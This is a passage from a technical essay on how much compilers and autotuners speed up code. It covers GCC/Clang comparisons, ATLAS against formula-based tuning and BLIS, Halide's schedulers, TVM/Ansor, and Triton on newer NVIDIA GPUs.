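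The target chip can also distort a comparison. A reader of Jones's post complained that compiling for a Pentium 4 kept newer versions of GCC from using newer instructions. Testing on a new chip instead puts older compilers at a disadvantage. An earlier guide from SUSE compares GCC 7.5 with GCC 14.2 on an AMD chip that the older compiler misidentifies as a much earlier model. GCC 7.5 therefore used 128-bit vector instructions where the chip could handle 512 bits, and SUSE attributes much of the newer compiler's advantage to this. Anyone who buys the chip does benefit, but this is the kind of gain that recurs with each new machine.

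SUSE's comparison of GCC 13 and GCC 15 avoids most of this bias, and it shows that a compiler's support for a chip doesn't guarantee fast code. Both compilers could use 512-bit vectors in x264, but its main loops are too short to fill them, so GCC 13's code ran slower. GCC 15 also uses narrower vectors to handle the leftover work.

Kapoulkine's library has a different bias, because Kapoulkine had already profiled the code and rewritten the slow parts, leaving less for a compiler to improve. By contrast, nobody had tuned the generated program in the *L-Systems* test, and no compiler developer had seen it. It sped up almost as much per year as Proebsting's Law predicts. But a generator can produce wasteful code that no programmer would write, so one such program is weak evidence about ordinary software.

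The hardest gain to measure comes from removing the overhead of abstractions, the layers that programmers add to make code easier to write. If the old and new compilers both remove this overhead at -O2, comparing them at that level shows no gain. The jump at -O1 in Clang gives an idea of how large the overhead can be. With Clang 8, the two programs that later jumped took more than twice as long at -O1 as at -O2, while the Perl interpreter took about the same time at both levels. Those two programs are written in C++, which encourages programmers to split work into many small functions, and the optimization missing at -O1 was most likely inlining.

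Tests that compare compilers released many years apart also exclude the newest language features, because the old compiler has to accept the source code. Kapoulkine had hoped to use LLVM 1.0, but it crashed on one of the files. The Clang study compiled its C++ programs under the language's 2003 standard. If newer compilers have reduced the run-time overhead of later language features, neither test could have measured the improvement.

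Finally, some differences have nothing to do with optimization. In SUSE's test, the fluid simulation lbm lost 45% of its speed with GCC 15 because its main loop happened to be placed at a memory address that slowed it down. In a suite of 13 programs, this slowdown alone lowers the overall score by about 4.5%, more than a year's progress at Proebsting's rate. SUSE therefore also reports the average without lbm.

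### How much faster the code could be

In *The Unseen Delta*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2026) provide evidence that much compiled code isn't close to the hardware's limits, so those limits don't make slow progress unavoidable. They compiled 54 programs at -O3 with GCC 15.1 and Clang 20.1 and ran them on the same Intel processor. The two versions differed in speed by more than 5% for 27 programs and by more than 10% for 16. In the most extreme case, a heat simulation, GCC's code needed 80.8% fewer clock cycles and so ran about five times as fast.

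Both compilers came out in spring 2025, so this study can't measure the rate of progress. But on each of those 27 programs, the slower compiler had not reached the hardware limit, because the other one produced faster code. GCC was faster on some programs and Clang on others, so each lacked improvements that the other already had.

Users can also get faster programs from a compiler they already have. SUSE compiled the 2017 integer suite with GCC 15 at -O2, then added link-time optimization, which lets the compiler work across separate source files, and profile-guided optimization, which uses measurements from a trial run. Together they raised the score by 15.6%, about as much as Kapoulkine found in a decade of LLVM releases. This gain is one-time and requires a representative trial run and a more complicated build.

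Even the standard optimization levels leave many choices untried. In GCC 4.5, -O2 turned on the same 91 of 174 optimization options for every program, and -O3 added seven more. Jones cites researchers who used a genetic algorithm to choose options for each program separately and gained up to 13% over the standard levels. At the 1.4% a year that Jones measured for 64-bit integer code, new releases would take about nine years to gain 13%.

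## ATLAS: what automatic search achieved and where it stopped

A genetic algorithm that picks compiler options for one program at a time is a small autotuner. ATLAS took this idea much further for matrix multiplication. Other researchers later replaced its search with formulas to find out how much the search had contributed, and programmers wrote faster libraries by hand. Together, the formula experiments and the handwritten libraries explain fairly precisely why ATLAS did not produce faster code.

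Gunnels, Henry and van de Geijn (2001) credit the earlier PHiPAC project with showing that a program could generate many differently tiled versions of matrix multiplication in C and tune them automatically. Whaley and Dongarra (1998) write in *Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software* that ATLAS began when its developers needed a fast version for Pentium computers running Linux, where PHiPAC's results had been disappointing. PHiPAC tuned each variant of the operation separately and usually took days to install. ATLAS reduced every variant to one small square multiplication, so it had only one routine to tune and finished in one to two hours for each number format.

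### Measuring the machine and filling the template

The search runs once, when a user installs ATLAS, and starts by measuring the machine. To find the size of the cache nearest the processor, ATLAS reads from smaller and smaller stretches of memory and looks for the biggest jump in speed. Whaley and colleagues had it test only powers of two to save time, so it would probably record a 48-kilobyte cache as 32 kilobytes. Other short tests estimate how many registers the chip has and how long a multiplication takes, and check whether one instruction can both multiply and add.

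ATLAS then generates C code from a template with two levels of tiling. The outer level divides the matrices into square tiles of side NB that suit the cache. The inner level multiplies two such tiles in small blocks of MU × NU entries:

```
for each MU x NU block in the tile of C:
  load the block into registers
  for k in 0 .. NB-1:
    load MU numbers from A and NU numbers from B
    multiply every pair and add the products to the block
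  store the block
```

Larger blocks need fewer loads. A 4 × 4 block does 16 multiplications for every 8 numbers loaded, while a 1 × 1 block loads two numbers for each multiplication. The number of registers, NR, limits the size:

MU·NU + MU + NU + Ls ≤ NR

The block of C occupies MU·NU registers, and the numbers from A and B occupy MU + NU. The other Ls registers hold products that the code has not yet added to C. A multiplication takes several clock cycles, so the code starts Ls of them before the first addition instead of waiting for each product. With 32 registers and Ls = 4, a 4 × 4 block fits because it needs 28 registers, but a 5 × 4 block needs 33, so the program would have to keep moving a number to memory and back.

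The cache limits NB in a similar way. In the earlier example, a 16-kilobyte cache held 2,048 numbers, and fitting three whole tiles into it gave a side of 26. That requirement is stricter than necessary, as Yotov, Li and colleagues, in *Is Search Really Necessary to Generate High-Performance BLAS?*, point out. (The BLAS are a standard set of linear-algebra routines, and ATLAS builds the most demanding ones from matrix multiplication.) If the loops finish one entry of C before starting the next and use one column of B at a time, only the tile of A has to stay in the cache throughout:

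NB² + NB + 1 ≤ 2048

A tile with side 44 needs 1,981 numbers and one with side 45 needs 2,071, so the largest tile that fits has side 44. By the earlier formula, increasing the side from 26 to 44 would remove about 40% of cache misses. On the Pentium III, which has a cache of this size, a more detailed formula gave 42 and ATLAS's search chose 44.

ATLAS times only sizes that are multiples of 4, from 16 up to 80 or the square root of the cache's capacity in numbers, whichever is smaller. For a cache that holds 2,048 numbers, that leaves eight sizes, and the largest is again 44. ATLAS keeps the fastest, then tunes MU and NU, then how many steps of the k loop to write out in a row, then Ls, and then the order of the loads. Tuning one setting at a time is quick, but it can miss good combinations because the earlier settings are tuned using guesses for the later ones. In tests by Yotov and colleagues,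 the search took from nine minutes on an Alpha to eight and a half hours on an Itanium 2.

### How close ATLAS came to vendor code and to peak

Whaley and Dongarra compared ATLAS with vendor libraries on 15 machines. For 500 × 500 matrices, ATLAS was faster on nine and at most 9% slower on the other six. The largest speedup, threefold on an HP workstation, means little because the team didn't have HP's best library. They also timed plain Fortran code on seven machines, and ATLAS ran about 3 to 15 times as fast.

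ATLAS sometimes matched a vendor's library without approaching the hardware limit. In the same timings, it reached 30% to 93% of peak across 17 machines, with a median of about two-thirds. On one SGI workstation, it beat the vendor's library by 56% but reached only 30% of peak.

ATLAS also depended on the C compiler that translated its output. On Intel's i860, it never exceeded 12 million operations a second, while the vendor's routine ran at more than 40 million. Whaley and Dongarra blamed the compiler, because rewriting the kernel in Fortran brought them close to the vendor's speed.

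Later versions of ATLAS did better, reaching 60% to 90% of peak on the eleven systems in the performance table on its website, and 76% or more on nine of them. On Intel's Core 2 the figure is 89%, so a replacement doing the same arithmetic could be at most 1 / 0.89 = 1.12 times as fast. The hardware therefore limited any successor on that chip to a much smaller gain than ATLAS had achieved over plain loops. The lowest figure, 60% on the Efficeon chip, would still allow a speedup by a factor of 1.67.

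These percentages reflect both the search and kernels that experts wrote by hand. ATLAS comes with these kernels, times them against its generated code during installation, and uses whichever is faster. Whaley and colleagues favoured this combination because a code generator can produce a huge number of versions but soon becomes too complicated for outsiders to extend, whereas a specialist can contribute a kernel for one chip without understanding the rest of the package.

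### Replacing the search with formulas

In 2005, Yotov and colleagues separated the two contributions. They excluded the hand-written kernels and kept ATLAS's code generator, but chose its settings with formulas like the two above instead of a search, so any difference in speed could come only from the settings. A separate tool spent about two minutes measuring each machine, and evaluating the formulas then took no measurable time.

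The table gives speeds, in millions of operations a second, for multiplying one pair of tiles. The "refined" column uses a formula the team corrected after seeing the first results, and the last column is for the complete ATLAS library with its hand-written kernels.

| Machine | Search | Formulas | Refined formulas | Full library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC Alpha 21264 | 1,281 | 1,189 | | 1,491 |
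| IBM Power 3 | 1,264 | 1,225 | | 1,257 |
| IBM Power 4 | 3,468 | 3,400 | | 3,468 |
| SGI R12K | 459 | 442 | | 464 |
| Sun UltraSPARC IIIi | 986 | 1,149 | | 1,695 |
| Intel Itanium 2 | 4,028 | 1,806 | | 4,891 |
| AMD Opteron 240 | 2,072 | 1,282 | 2,050 | 2,608 |
| AMD Athlon MP | 1,531 | 1,239 | 1,544 | 2,512 |
| Intel Pentium III | 894 | 841 | 916 | 951 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 1,504 | 913 | 1,445 | 3,317 |

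The original formulas came within 8% of the search on five machines and beat it on the Sun. The search was clearly ahead on the other four.

ATLAS's biggest win was on the Itanium 2. The formula used the size of the chip's nearest cache, 16 kilobytes, and gave a tile of side 30. But the Itanium 2 doesn't store floating-point numbers in that cache, so the tile was far too small. ATLAS based its search on the next cache and chose a side of 80. This fits *Speeding up the Level 3 BLAS*, by ATLAS's developers, which defines the nearest cache as the first one the floating-point unit can reach.

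However, 80 was also the largest size ATLAS would try. When Yotov and colleagues tested bigger tiles, one of side 360, sized for the third cache, ran at about 4,600 million operations a second, 14% faster than ATLAS's choice. The search had beaten the formula and still stopped at the edge of its own search space. (Such a cap has some justification, since very large tiles can slow down programs that multiply smaller matrices.)

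On the Opteron, the search found a solution the team hadn't thought of. The generated code could use eight registers, so the register constraint gave a block of 2 × 1. ATLAS chose 6 × 1, which needs at least 13 registers by the same constraint. The larger block works because it is only one column wide, so the code uses each number from A only once. It can load that number into a temporary register, use it and overwrite it. The block therefore needs only eight registers: six for C, one for B and one temporary. The Opteron also runs instructions out of order and assigns spare internal registers to the temporary, so the constant overwriting causes little delay.

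ATLAS reached this arrangement by luck. The winning version assumed a combined multiply-and-add instruction, which the Opteron doesn't have, and that assumption made GCC rearrange the code into the better form. Once the team understood why this version was fast, they wrote a rule for it. When the constraint gives a block one column wide, the rule sets MU to NR − 2 and leaves the ordering of instructions to the chip.

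With that rule, the formulas reached 2,050 million operations a second on the Opteron, compared with 2,072 million for the search, and they nearly matched or beat the search on the Athlon and both Pentiums. But the team wrote the rule after seeing what the search had found, so these results don't show that the formulas would have done as well without the search.

On the Sun, the search did worse than the formulas because ATLAS measured the cache as 16 kilobytes when it was 64, and so tried no tile with a side longer than 44. The formulas used the correct size and chose a side of 84, and their code was 17% faster. A side of 208, sized for the second-level cache, would have been faster still, at about 1,380 million operations a second. As on the Itanium 2, ATLAS had run out of versions to try when the hardware could still run faster code.

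### The Pentium 4 and the missing instructions

On the Pentium 4, the refined formulas and the search produced code with speeds within 4% of each other, but the full library was more than twice as fast as either. Its kernels used SSE2, a set of instructions that can process two 8-byte numbers at once. Neither ATLAS's code generator nor the C compilers of the time used SSE2 on this chip, so no choice of tile size or unrolling could produce code that did.

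ATLAS's performance table counts two operations per clock cycle as the Pentium 4's peak, or 4 billion a second for the 2 GHz chip in this test. The versions compare as follows:

| Version | Billion operations a second | Percent of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas | 0.91 | 23% |
| Refined formulas | 1.45 | 36% |
| ATLAS's search | 1.50 | 38% |
| Best block in a sweep of register-tile sizes | 1.61 | 40% |
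| Limit without two-number instructions | 2.00 | 50% |
| Experts' SSE2 kernel | 3.32 | 83% |

The limit is 2 billion because the Pentium 4, as Yotov and colleagues mention, can start a multiplication only every second cycle. Matrix multiplication needs about as many additions as multiplications, so code that handles one number at a time can't average more than one operation per cycle. Even a perfect search of ATLAS's template could therefore have improved on its result by at most a third. The sweep, which varied only MU and NU, gave a 7% improvement.

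The search space was saturated at less than half of the chip's peak speed. Moving from the refined formulas to the search had gained 4%, and the sweep had gained another 7%. A person then wrote different instructions that more than doubled the speed, although the small gains from better settings might have suggested that the work was finished. The expert kernel ran at 83% of peak and could improve by at most another factor of 1.2, so the hardware had become the main limit.

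ATLAS's own table gives 77% of peak for a 2.6 GHz Pentium 4. The generated code in this test reached 38%, so about half of the published performance came from experts rather than from the search.

Other machines had similar gaps. On the Sun, the full library ran 1.7 times as fast as the generated code. The library's kernel fetched parts of the next tiles before it needed them, and the generator couldn't produce code that did this. Yotov and colleagues concluded that closing the gap on the Opteron would take a new code generator that could handle vector and prefetch instructions.

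On the Power 3, by contrast, the search came close to the hardware limit by itself. The processor has two arithmetic units that can each do a multiply and an add every cycle, which gives a peak of 1,500 million operations a second at 375 MHz. The generated code reached 84% of that peak, and the full library was no faster.

### GotoBLAS and BLIS

ATLAS also didn't use the caches in the best available way, so adding instructions to its template would not have fixed everything. It sized its square tile mainly for one cache and had only a simple form of tiling for a second. Kazushige Goto, at the University of Texas, designed an algorithm that keeps a different part of the matrices in each cache. *The MOMMS Family of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (Smith and van de Geijn, 2019) describes how the algorithm copies a roughly square block of A and a panel of B into a convenient order, then keeps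 the block in the second-level cache and the panel in the third.

The block of A can then be much bigger. For Intel's Sandy Bridge chip, experts chose a 96 × 256 block, which holds 24,576 numbers, while the largest tile ATLAS would try holds 6,400. The second-level cache is slower than the first, but it can still supply numbers fast enough because the processor uses each one several times after loading it. No value of NB produces this arrangement, since NB sets only the side of a square tile.

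Goto and van de Geijn, in *Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication*, report near-peak performance on a broad selection of machines. Other programmers now maintain Goto's library, GotoBLAS, as OpenBLAS. Libraries of this design almost always beat ATLAS, even when ATLAS starts from a hand-written kernel, according to Low, Igual and colleagues in *Analytical Modeling is Enough for High Performance BLIS*. They cite this result without figures, and several of them had worked on BLIS, a newer library of the same design. In tests by Yotov and colleagues on the Alpha, ATLAS ran 16% faster with kernels that Goto had written than with its own generated code.

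BLIS divides the computation into six nested loops. Five are in C, and the sixth belongs to a micro-kernel that a programmer writes for each type of chip, usually in assembly language. Five numbers then describe a version of the program: the sides mr and nr of the register block, and the dimensions kc, mc and nc of the larger blocks. Low and colleagues derived formulas for them. For the register block the condition is:

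mr·nr ≥ numbers per instruction × delay in cycles × instructions per cycle

On Sandy Bridge, one instruction handles four numbers, and a multiplication followed by an addition takes 8 cycles. The formula assumes the chip can start one such pair every cycle. To avoid waiting, the micro-kernel must work on at least 4 × 8 × 1 = 32 entries of C at once. Making the sides as equal as possible, with one a multiple of 4, gives a block of 8 × 4.

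The length kc depends on the nearest cache, which holds 32 kilobytes and has eight places for each group of addresses. The formula assigns four places to A and two to B, and leaves two for C. A's share is 16 kilobytes. The micro-kernel reads A in strips 8 numbers wide, at 8 bytes per number, so:

kc = 16,384 / (8 × 8) = 256

BLIS's developers had settled on 8 × 4 and 256 by tuning the library by hand. Low and colleagues made the same comparison on four chips from Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments, for every number except nc, which hardly mattered on these chips. The formulas matched the hand-tuned values in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was mc on AMD's Kaveri, where the formula gave 1,792 and the hand-tuned value was 1,368. With 1,788, the closest value to the formula's that BLIS allows, the multiplication ran 2% slower than with 1,368.

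OpenBLAS differed from the formulas in one place, using a hand-picked 8 × 2 register block on the Kaveri where the formula gives 4 × 6. An autotuner that OpenBLAS's developers had built chose 6 × 4, the same block as the formula's with its dimensions swapped, so the hand-picked block was probably worse.

Low and colleagues provide stronger evidence for formulas than the ATLAS experiment does. They objected that Yotov and colleagues had matched a design that was already second-best, using a model with a single simple cache and no vector instructions. Their formulas matched some of the best hand-tuned code available, but the comparison covered only four chips, one number format and single-core programs. Low and colleagues also warned that on low-power chips with little memory bandwidth, the register block might need to be larger than their formula gives.

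For Goto's design, then, searching over these five numbers adds almost nothing, because a short calculation already gives values that are the best or very close to it. Where the code also runs near peak, there is little speed left to gain from the hardware. ATLAS was meant to help software keep pace with new hardware, and for these settings formulas do that faster than a search, because they need only the manufacturer's specifications, whereas an autotuner can't start until somebody has the chip to run it on.

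The formulas give the micro-kernel's dimensions, but a programmer still has to write the micro-kernel. *Co-Design of the Dense Linear Algebra Software Stack for Multicore Processors* (2023) notes that most fast matrix-multiplication routines still do their arithmetic in such a small, processor-specific component.

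## Halide, TVM and Triton: widening what is searched

ATLAS covered a single family of routines, and on several chips the fastest code was not among the versions it could generate. Halide widened the search to include the order of work across a whole chain of operations, and TVM did much the same for neural networks on many kinds of chip. Triton left the large decisions to the programmer and searched only a few settings, yet it became the most widely used of the three.

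### One blur, four schedules

Halide is a language for image processing. A Halide program separates the algorithm, which defines the value of every pixel, from the schedule. Hall and colleagues credit Halide with popularizing this separation.

Ragan-Kelley, Barnes and colleagues (2013), in *Halide*, explain the choices in a schedule with a simple blur, which adds up the 3 × 3 block of pixels around each point. Adding three pixels across, and then three of those sums downwards, takes two short passes:

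```
rowsum(x, y) = in(x-1, y) + in(x, y) + in(x+1, y)
blurred(x, y) = rowsum(x, y-1) + rowsum(x, y) + rowsum(x, y+1)
```

These lines don't specify the order of the work. On a 3072 × 2048 pixel image, the program could compute all 6.3 million row sums first and then the blurred image. Much of that work can run in parallel, but up to 18.9 million operations pass between computing a row sum and using it, and by then the sum has probably left the cache.

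The program could instead compute three row sums just before each output pixel and discard them after use. Each row sum contributes to three output pixels, so the program computes it three times. This triples the work in the first pass and leaves the second unchanged, so the total doubles.

Tiles avoid most of both costs. If the program works on squares of 32 × 32 output pixels, each square needs 34 rows of sums, because the blur reaches one row above and one row below. The first pass then does 34/32 of the original work, about 6% extra, which adds 3% to the total. (Ragan-Kelley and colleagues list the 6% in the same column as the doubling, although it counts only the first pass.)

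A fourth schedule keeps the latest three rows of sums and moves down the image. It repeats no work, but each output row needs sums from the rows before it, so the program can work on only one row at a time.

| Schedule | Work in first pass | Total work | Longest wait before reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the whole intermediate image | 1× | 1× | 18.9 million operations |
| Recompute for every pixel | 3× | 2× | 9 |
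| Tiles of 32 rows | 1.06× | 1.03× | 3,264 |
| Moving window of three rows | 1× | 1× | 18,432 |

With the same use of cores and vector instructions, the tiled version ran 10 times as fast as the one that stored the whole intermediate image. A mixed version cut the image into strips of eight rows and used a moving window inside each strip. It was 10% faster than the tiled version on one machine but 10% slower on another.

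Many compilers would never try the tiled version, because it does some arithmetic twice. Adams, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning to Optimize Halide with Tree Search and Random Programs* that compilers using integer programming to choose loop orders leave out schedules that repeat work. A C programmer can write any of the four versions but has to rewrite the loops each time, whereas a Halide programmer changes only the schedule.

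### Halide's schedulers against experts

The 2013 system also included an autotuner that searched for schedules with a genetic algorithm. It timed a population of 128 schedules, carried the fastest into the next round, and filled the other places by combining schedules, altering them or generating new ones at random. One photo filter with 99 stages had at least 10⁷²⁰ possible schedules, so the autotuner could not try them all. Tuning a program took between two hours and two days.

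Ragan-Kelley and colleagues compared the results with the best expert code they could find, on a quad-core Intel Xeon:

| Program | Experts' code | Tuned Halide | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 13 ms | 11 ms | 1.2× |
| Bilateral grid | 158 ms | 36 ms | 4.4× |
| Camera pipeline | 49 ms | 14 ms | 3.4× |
| Multi-scale interpolation | 54 ms | 32 ms | 1.7× |
| Local Laplacian filter | 189 ms | 113 ms | 1.7× |

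The largest speedup, for the bilateral grid, has the weakest baseline. The experts' version of this program, which smooths an image but keeps its edges, used one of the chip's four cores because a simple attempt to parallelize it had made it slower. The geometric mean of the five speedups is 2.2, or 1.9 without the bilateral grid.

Halide's published GPU speedups use different baselines. On an NVIDIA Tesla C2070, tuned Halide ran the bilateral grid 2.3 times as fast as hand-written GPU code. For the local Laplacian filter, which adjusts contrast in photographs, the published speedup of 9 compares Halide on the GPU with the experts' version on the CPU. Halide's CPU version was already 1.7 times as fast as the experts' version, and moving it to the GPU supplied the remaining factor of 5.4.

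Programming effort fell more reliably than running time. Adobe's engineers had spent several months on a version of the local Laplacian filter, including two to three weeks on optimization. The Halide version took a day to write and had 52 lines instead of 262.

The schedules didn't always work well on other hardware or image sizes. When Ragan-Kelley and colleagues adapted the filter's best GPU schedule to the CPU, it ran 7 times slower than the best CPU schedule. A blur schedule tuned on a 30-megapixel image was 16 times slower than necessary on a 0.3-megapixel one. Retuning would recover those losses, but the team doubted that this kind of search was ready for everyday use. The search was sensitive to noise in the timings and sometimes got stuck and had to start again.

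#### Faster choices from a smaller set

In 2016, *Automatically Scheduling Halide Image Processing Pipelines*, by Ravi Teja Mullapudi and colleagues, introduced a scheduler that estimated each option's performance with a simple formula instead of running and timing it. The scheduler finished in seconds, and they found its schedules competitive with those of expert Halide programmers, and often better. To run this quickly, it considered only one level of tiling and used fixed rules for parallelism, vectorization and unrolling.

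The 2016 scheduler's result looked less impressive three years later, when Adams and colleagues tested 16 applications on an Intel Core i9 and found that experts' schedules were on average 70% faster than the scheduler's. Some of the applications had also been in the 2016 tests, but the suite was larger and the chip was newer.

Adams and colleagues then built a scheduler that could nest tiles inside tiles and use moving windows. It works backwards from the program's output, making two decisions for each stage. After each decision, beam search keeps only the 32 most promising partial schedules and extends those. A cost model trained on timings of hundreds of thousands of random programs and schedules ranks the candidates, so the scheduler doesn't have to run them.

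They also tested how much the wider search space mattered by confining the new search to the old kinds of schedule:

| Source of the schedules | Average speed, 2016 scheduler = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2016 scheduler with its three cost settings tuned | 1.21 |
| New search, old kinds of schedule | 1.28 |
| New search, all its kinds of schedule | 1.75 |
| The same, plus about ten minutes of timing runs | 1.95 |
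| The same, plus three hours of timing and retraining | 2.35 |
| Human experts | 1.70 |

A much better search of the 2016 scheduler's search space gained 28% in speed. Widening the space raised the total gain to 75%, a further improvement of 37% (1.75 / 1.28 = 1.37), so the larger gain came from schedules the 2016 scheduler could not consider.

When given three hours per program, the new scheduler beat the experts by 38%. One expert schedule, for an image-upsampling filter, was unusually poor, although a co-creator of Halide had written it. Without that program, the experts' average rises to 2.1. If the scheduler's average stays near 2.35, its lead shrinks to about 12%.

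GPUs needed further work because their memory and threads impose different limits. In *Efficient Automatic Scheduling of Imaging and Vision Pipelines for the GPU*, Anderson, Adams and colleagues (2021) reported schedules 1.7 times as fast on average as those of earlier automatic tools. The schedules were roughly as fast as those written by human experts, who were a demanding baseline because they knew the automatic results and were trying to beat them.

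Halide's schedulers remain in use for imaging. Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, currently documents the 2019 scheduler for its developers.

### TVM: from templates to rules

TVM, a compiler for neural networks, adopted Halide's separation of algorithm and schedule and added scheduling operations for GPUs and specialized chips. Its first autotuner, AutoTVM, still needed an expert to write a template for each kind of operation, such as a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over an image.

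Such a template can have billions of settings for one GPU operation, and compiling and running one version takes a few seconds. At two seconds each, a billion versions would take 63 years. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, therefore had AutoTVM learn to predict which versions were worth timing:

```
until the trial budget runs out:
  search the template's settings for low predicted cost
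  pick a batch of 64, including a few at random
  time the batch on the real chip
  retrain the cost model on all timings so far
```

The model doesn't need to predict the running time itself. It only has to put versions in the right order, and its training penalizes pairs that it ranks wrongly. If version i proved slower than version j, the pair adds this amount to the penalty:

log(1 + exp(−(fᵢ − fⱼ)))

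Here f is the predicted cost. If the model gave i a cost 3 higher than j's, as it should have, the penalty is 0.05. If it gave i a cost 3 lower, the penalty is 3.05.

In tests on an NVIDIA Titan X, this method found convolution kernels twice as fast as those from random search. Reusing timings from earlier operations made the search itself 2 to 10 times faster. These gains made the same template much more useful, but the search still could not go beyond the limits the expert had set.

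*TVM* (2018) compares the speed of its compiler on whole neural networks with that of MXNet and TensorFlow, two frameworks that relied on NVIDIA's libraries. On the Titan X, TVM was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast. The largest speedup came from a game-playing network with an unusual convolution that NVIDIA's cuDNN library handled badly. On a mobile GPU, the ARM Mali-T860, TVM was 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as ARM's own library.

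Part of the gain came from fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel. A library can offer only the combinations its developers have written. These speedups therefore don't measure how much better AutoTVM was than NVIDIA's experts at writing the same kernel.

TVM also reduced the work of supporting new hardware. Its developers added support for an experimental accelerator with about 2,000 lines of Python. This supports the view that automatic tools are most valuable on new machines, before vendors have built mature libraries for them.

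#### Generating the structure

Templates took a lot of work to write, and by 2020 TVM's repository held more than 15,000 lines of them. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with six general rules. One rule tiles a loop at several levels if the operation reuses its data. Another does the same and also merges the next operation into the tiles, and a third splits a long sum into parts that can run in parallel.

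Ansor applies the rules in every permitted order to produce program outlines called sketches. It then fills in tile sizes and other details at random and improves the resulting programs through a genetic search that uses a learned cost model. The user supplies only the mathematical definition of the operation.

Ansor's rules reached programs that earlier tools could not. For example, Halide's 2019 scheduler did not split the summing loop of a matrix multiplication, so it could not tile all three loops. Ansor also predicted speed only for complete programs. When Zheng and colleagues used their cost model to compare barely started programs, it did no better than chance, which suggests that a beam search can discard good schedules early.

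On complete neural networks, Ansor ran between 1.0 and 21.8 times as fast as AutoTVM. Compared with the best alternative for each network, including vendor libraries, its largest speedups were:

| Chip | Largest speedup over the best alternative |
|---|---|
| Intel server CPU | 3.8× |
| ARM CPU in a Raspberry Pi | 2.6× |
| NVIDIA V100 GPU | 1.7× |

These figures are maximums, and some networks gained nothing. The largest gains came with an image-generating network whose main operation, a transposed convolution, multiplies many numbers by zero. Ansor's tiling and unrolling let the compiler remove those multiplications. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, AutoTVM already did very well on the Intel chip because experts had put a lot of work into its convolution templates.

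Ansor also needed much less time to reach AutoTVM's speed on the Intel chip:

| Network | AutoTVM | Ansor |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.9 hours | 76 minutes |
| MobileNet-V2 | 16.2 hours | 11 minutes |
| BERT | 3.3 hours | 4.4 minutes |

Some of this saving came from spending the search time on the slowest parts of a network instead of dividing it equally among all parts. The search still took several hours per network.

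The tests had two important restrictions. For single operations on the CPU, Zheng and colleagues switched off the chip's widest vector instructions, because Halide's cost model didn't support them. Ansor's speedups there, between 1.1 and 22.5 over the other search tools, therefore don't describe the chip at full strength. (The tests of whole networks used those instructions.)

The restriction on GPUs matters more today. All the tests used 32-bit numbers, and Ansor made poor use of Tensor Cores, the units that multiply small matrices of 16-bit numbers. On the V100, these are about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Ansor could search billions of programs and still miss most of the chip's speed, as ATLAS had missed the Pentium 4's vector instructions.

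Researchers still build on Ansor, which became TVM's AutoScheduler. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) keeps Ansor's search space but changes how candidates are evaluated, to reduce the compute needed for tuning.

### Triton: a smaller search

*Triton* (Tillet, Kung and Cox, 2019) describes a different approach, a language in which the programmer writes operations on whole tiles. A tiled matrix multiplication in Triton reads like ordinary sequential code, with no mention of threads.

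The compiler handles the work within each tile. It divides the tile's numbers among threads so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring memory, chooses which tiles to keep in the chip's fast shared memory, and makes threads wait for one another where necessary. It can also start loading the next tile early.

Little remains to tune in Triton because the programmer has already chosen the algorithm, the order of the tiles and the operations to merge, which are the decisions that Ansor was built to make. Triton's first version had at most three levels of tile size in each dimension, and its autotuner tried three powers of two for each level. It could therefore try every combination, since there were at most 27 per dimension.

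On a GeForce GTX 1070, Triton's matrix multiplication was generally on par with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, and both exceeded 90% of peak performance on some tasks. AutoTVM and two other tools were mostly 2 to 3 times slower than Triton, although AutoTVM came within a factor of 2 when the matrix dimensions were multiples of 32. cuBLAS was clearly faster than Triton on some small matrices, where it split long sums into independent pieces to keep the chip busy.

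These results fit with TVM being faster than frameworks that used NVIDIA's libraries. NVIDIA's experts had worked hardest on common operations such as large matrix multiplications, and TVM gained most on operations they had optimized less. Triton's convolution results show a similar effect. Triton beat one of cuDNN's methods on layers from ResNet, but this was a weak baseline because cuDNN had a better method for those layers.

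#### Why the tool that automates less spread further

Triton probably benefited most from letting programmers change the algorithm. A Halide or TVM schedule can reorder a computation but has to preserve its definition. FlashAttention's running softmax needed a new definition, which a programmer can write in Triton. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues used Ansor to tune part of attention, a matrix multiplication followed by a softmax, but none of Ansor's six rules could have introduced the running softmax.

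Triton can also express irregular computations, such as those that skip blocks of zeros or look up addresses in a table. Tillet and colleagues pointed out that existing tools handled these poorly. Ansor accepted only dense data with dimensions fixed in advance, which is awkward for language models because texts vary in length.

Convenience mattered too. A programmer can test a change to a Triton kernel almost at once, whereas a complete Ansor search takes hours. Triton programmers still avoid most of the tedious work that CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level language, requires.

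PyTorch 2's compiler may now be the largest source of Triton code. PyTorch can compile a neural network instead of running its operations one by one, and it often does so by generating Triton code, as Hamza explains in a blog post on GPU languages. Many people therefore run Triton kernels without writing any. Much of the generated code merges simple steps, such as additions, scaling and normalization, that would otherwise each read and write main memory. For large matrix multiplications, PyTorch normally calls the vendor's library, though users can have it time Triton versions as well.

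### New chips and the return of manual control

Triton's division of labour between programmer and compiler works as long as the compiler can use the chip efficiently. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are harder to compile for. The fastest kernels on these GPUs assign different tasks to different groups of threads, as FlashAttention-3 does. Triton programmers can't do this directly because the language doesn't expose threads.

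Attention kernels written by experts have outperformed Triton versions on two recent chips. On the H100, a Hopper chip, FlashAttention-3 was faster than a Triton version that already used the chip's new instructions. On the B200, a Triton kernel reached only 37–48% of FlashAttention-4's speed.

When Triton gained support for Blackwell in early 2025, NVIDIA reported that Triton's matrix multiplication kernels used relatively little of the chip's capacity if the inner dimension, the length of each sum, was small. Programmers could work around the problem by dividing the tiles further by hand. NVIDIA expected the compiler to eventually fix it by automatically dividing the jobs among groups of threads.

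Triton's *Introduction to Gluon* acknowledges that hand-tuned low-level code can outperform the Triton compiler's output, and that the user can then do little about it. Triton's developers responded with a second language, Gluon, which gives programmers direct control of shared memory, the division of work among threads, and chip-specific features, according to Triton's *Gluon Overview*.

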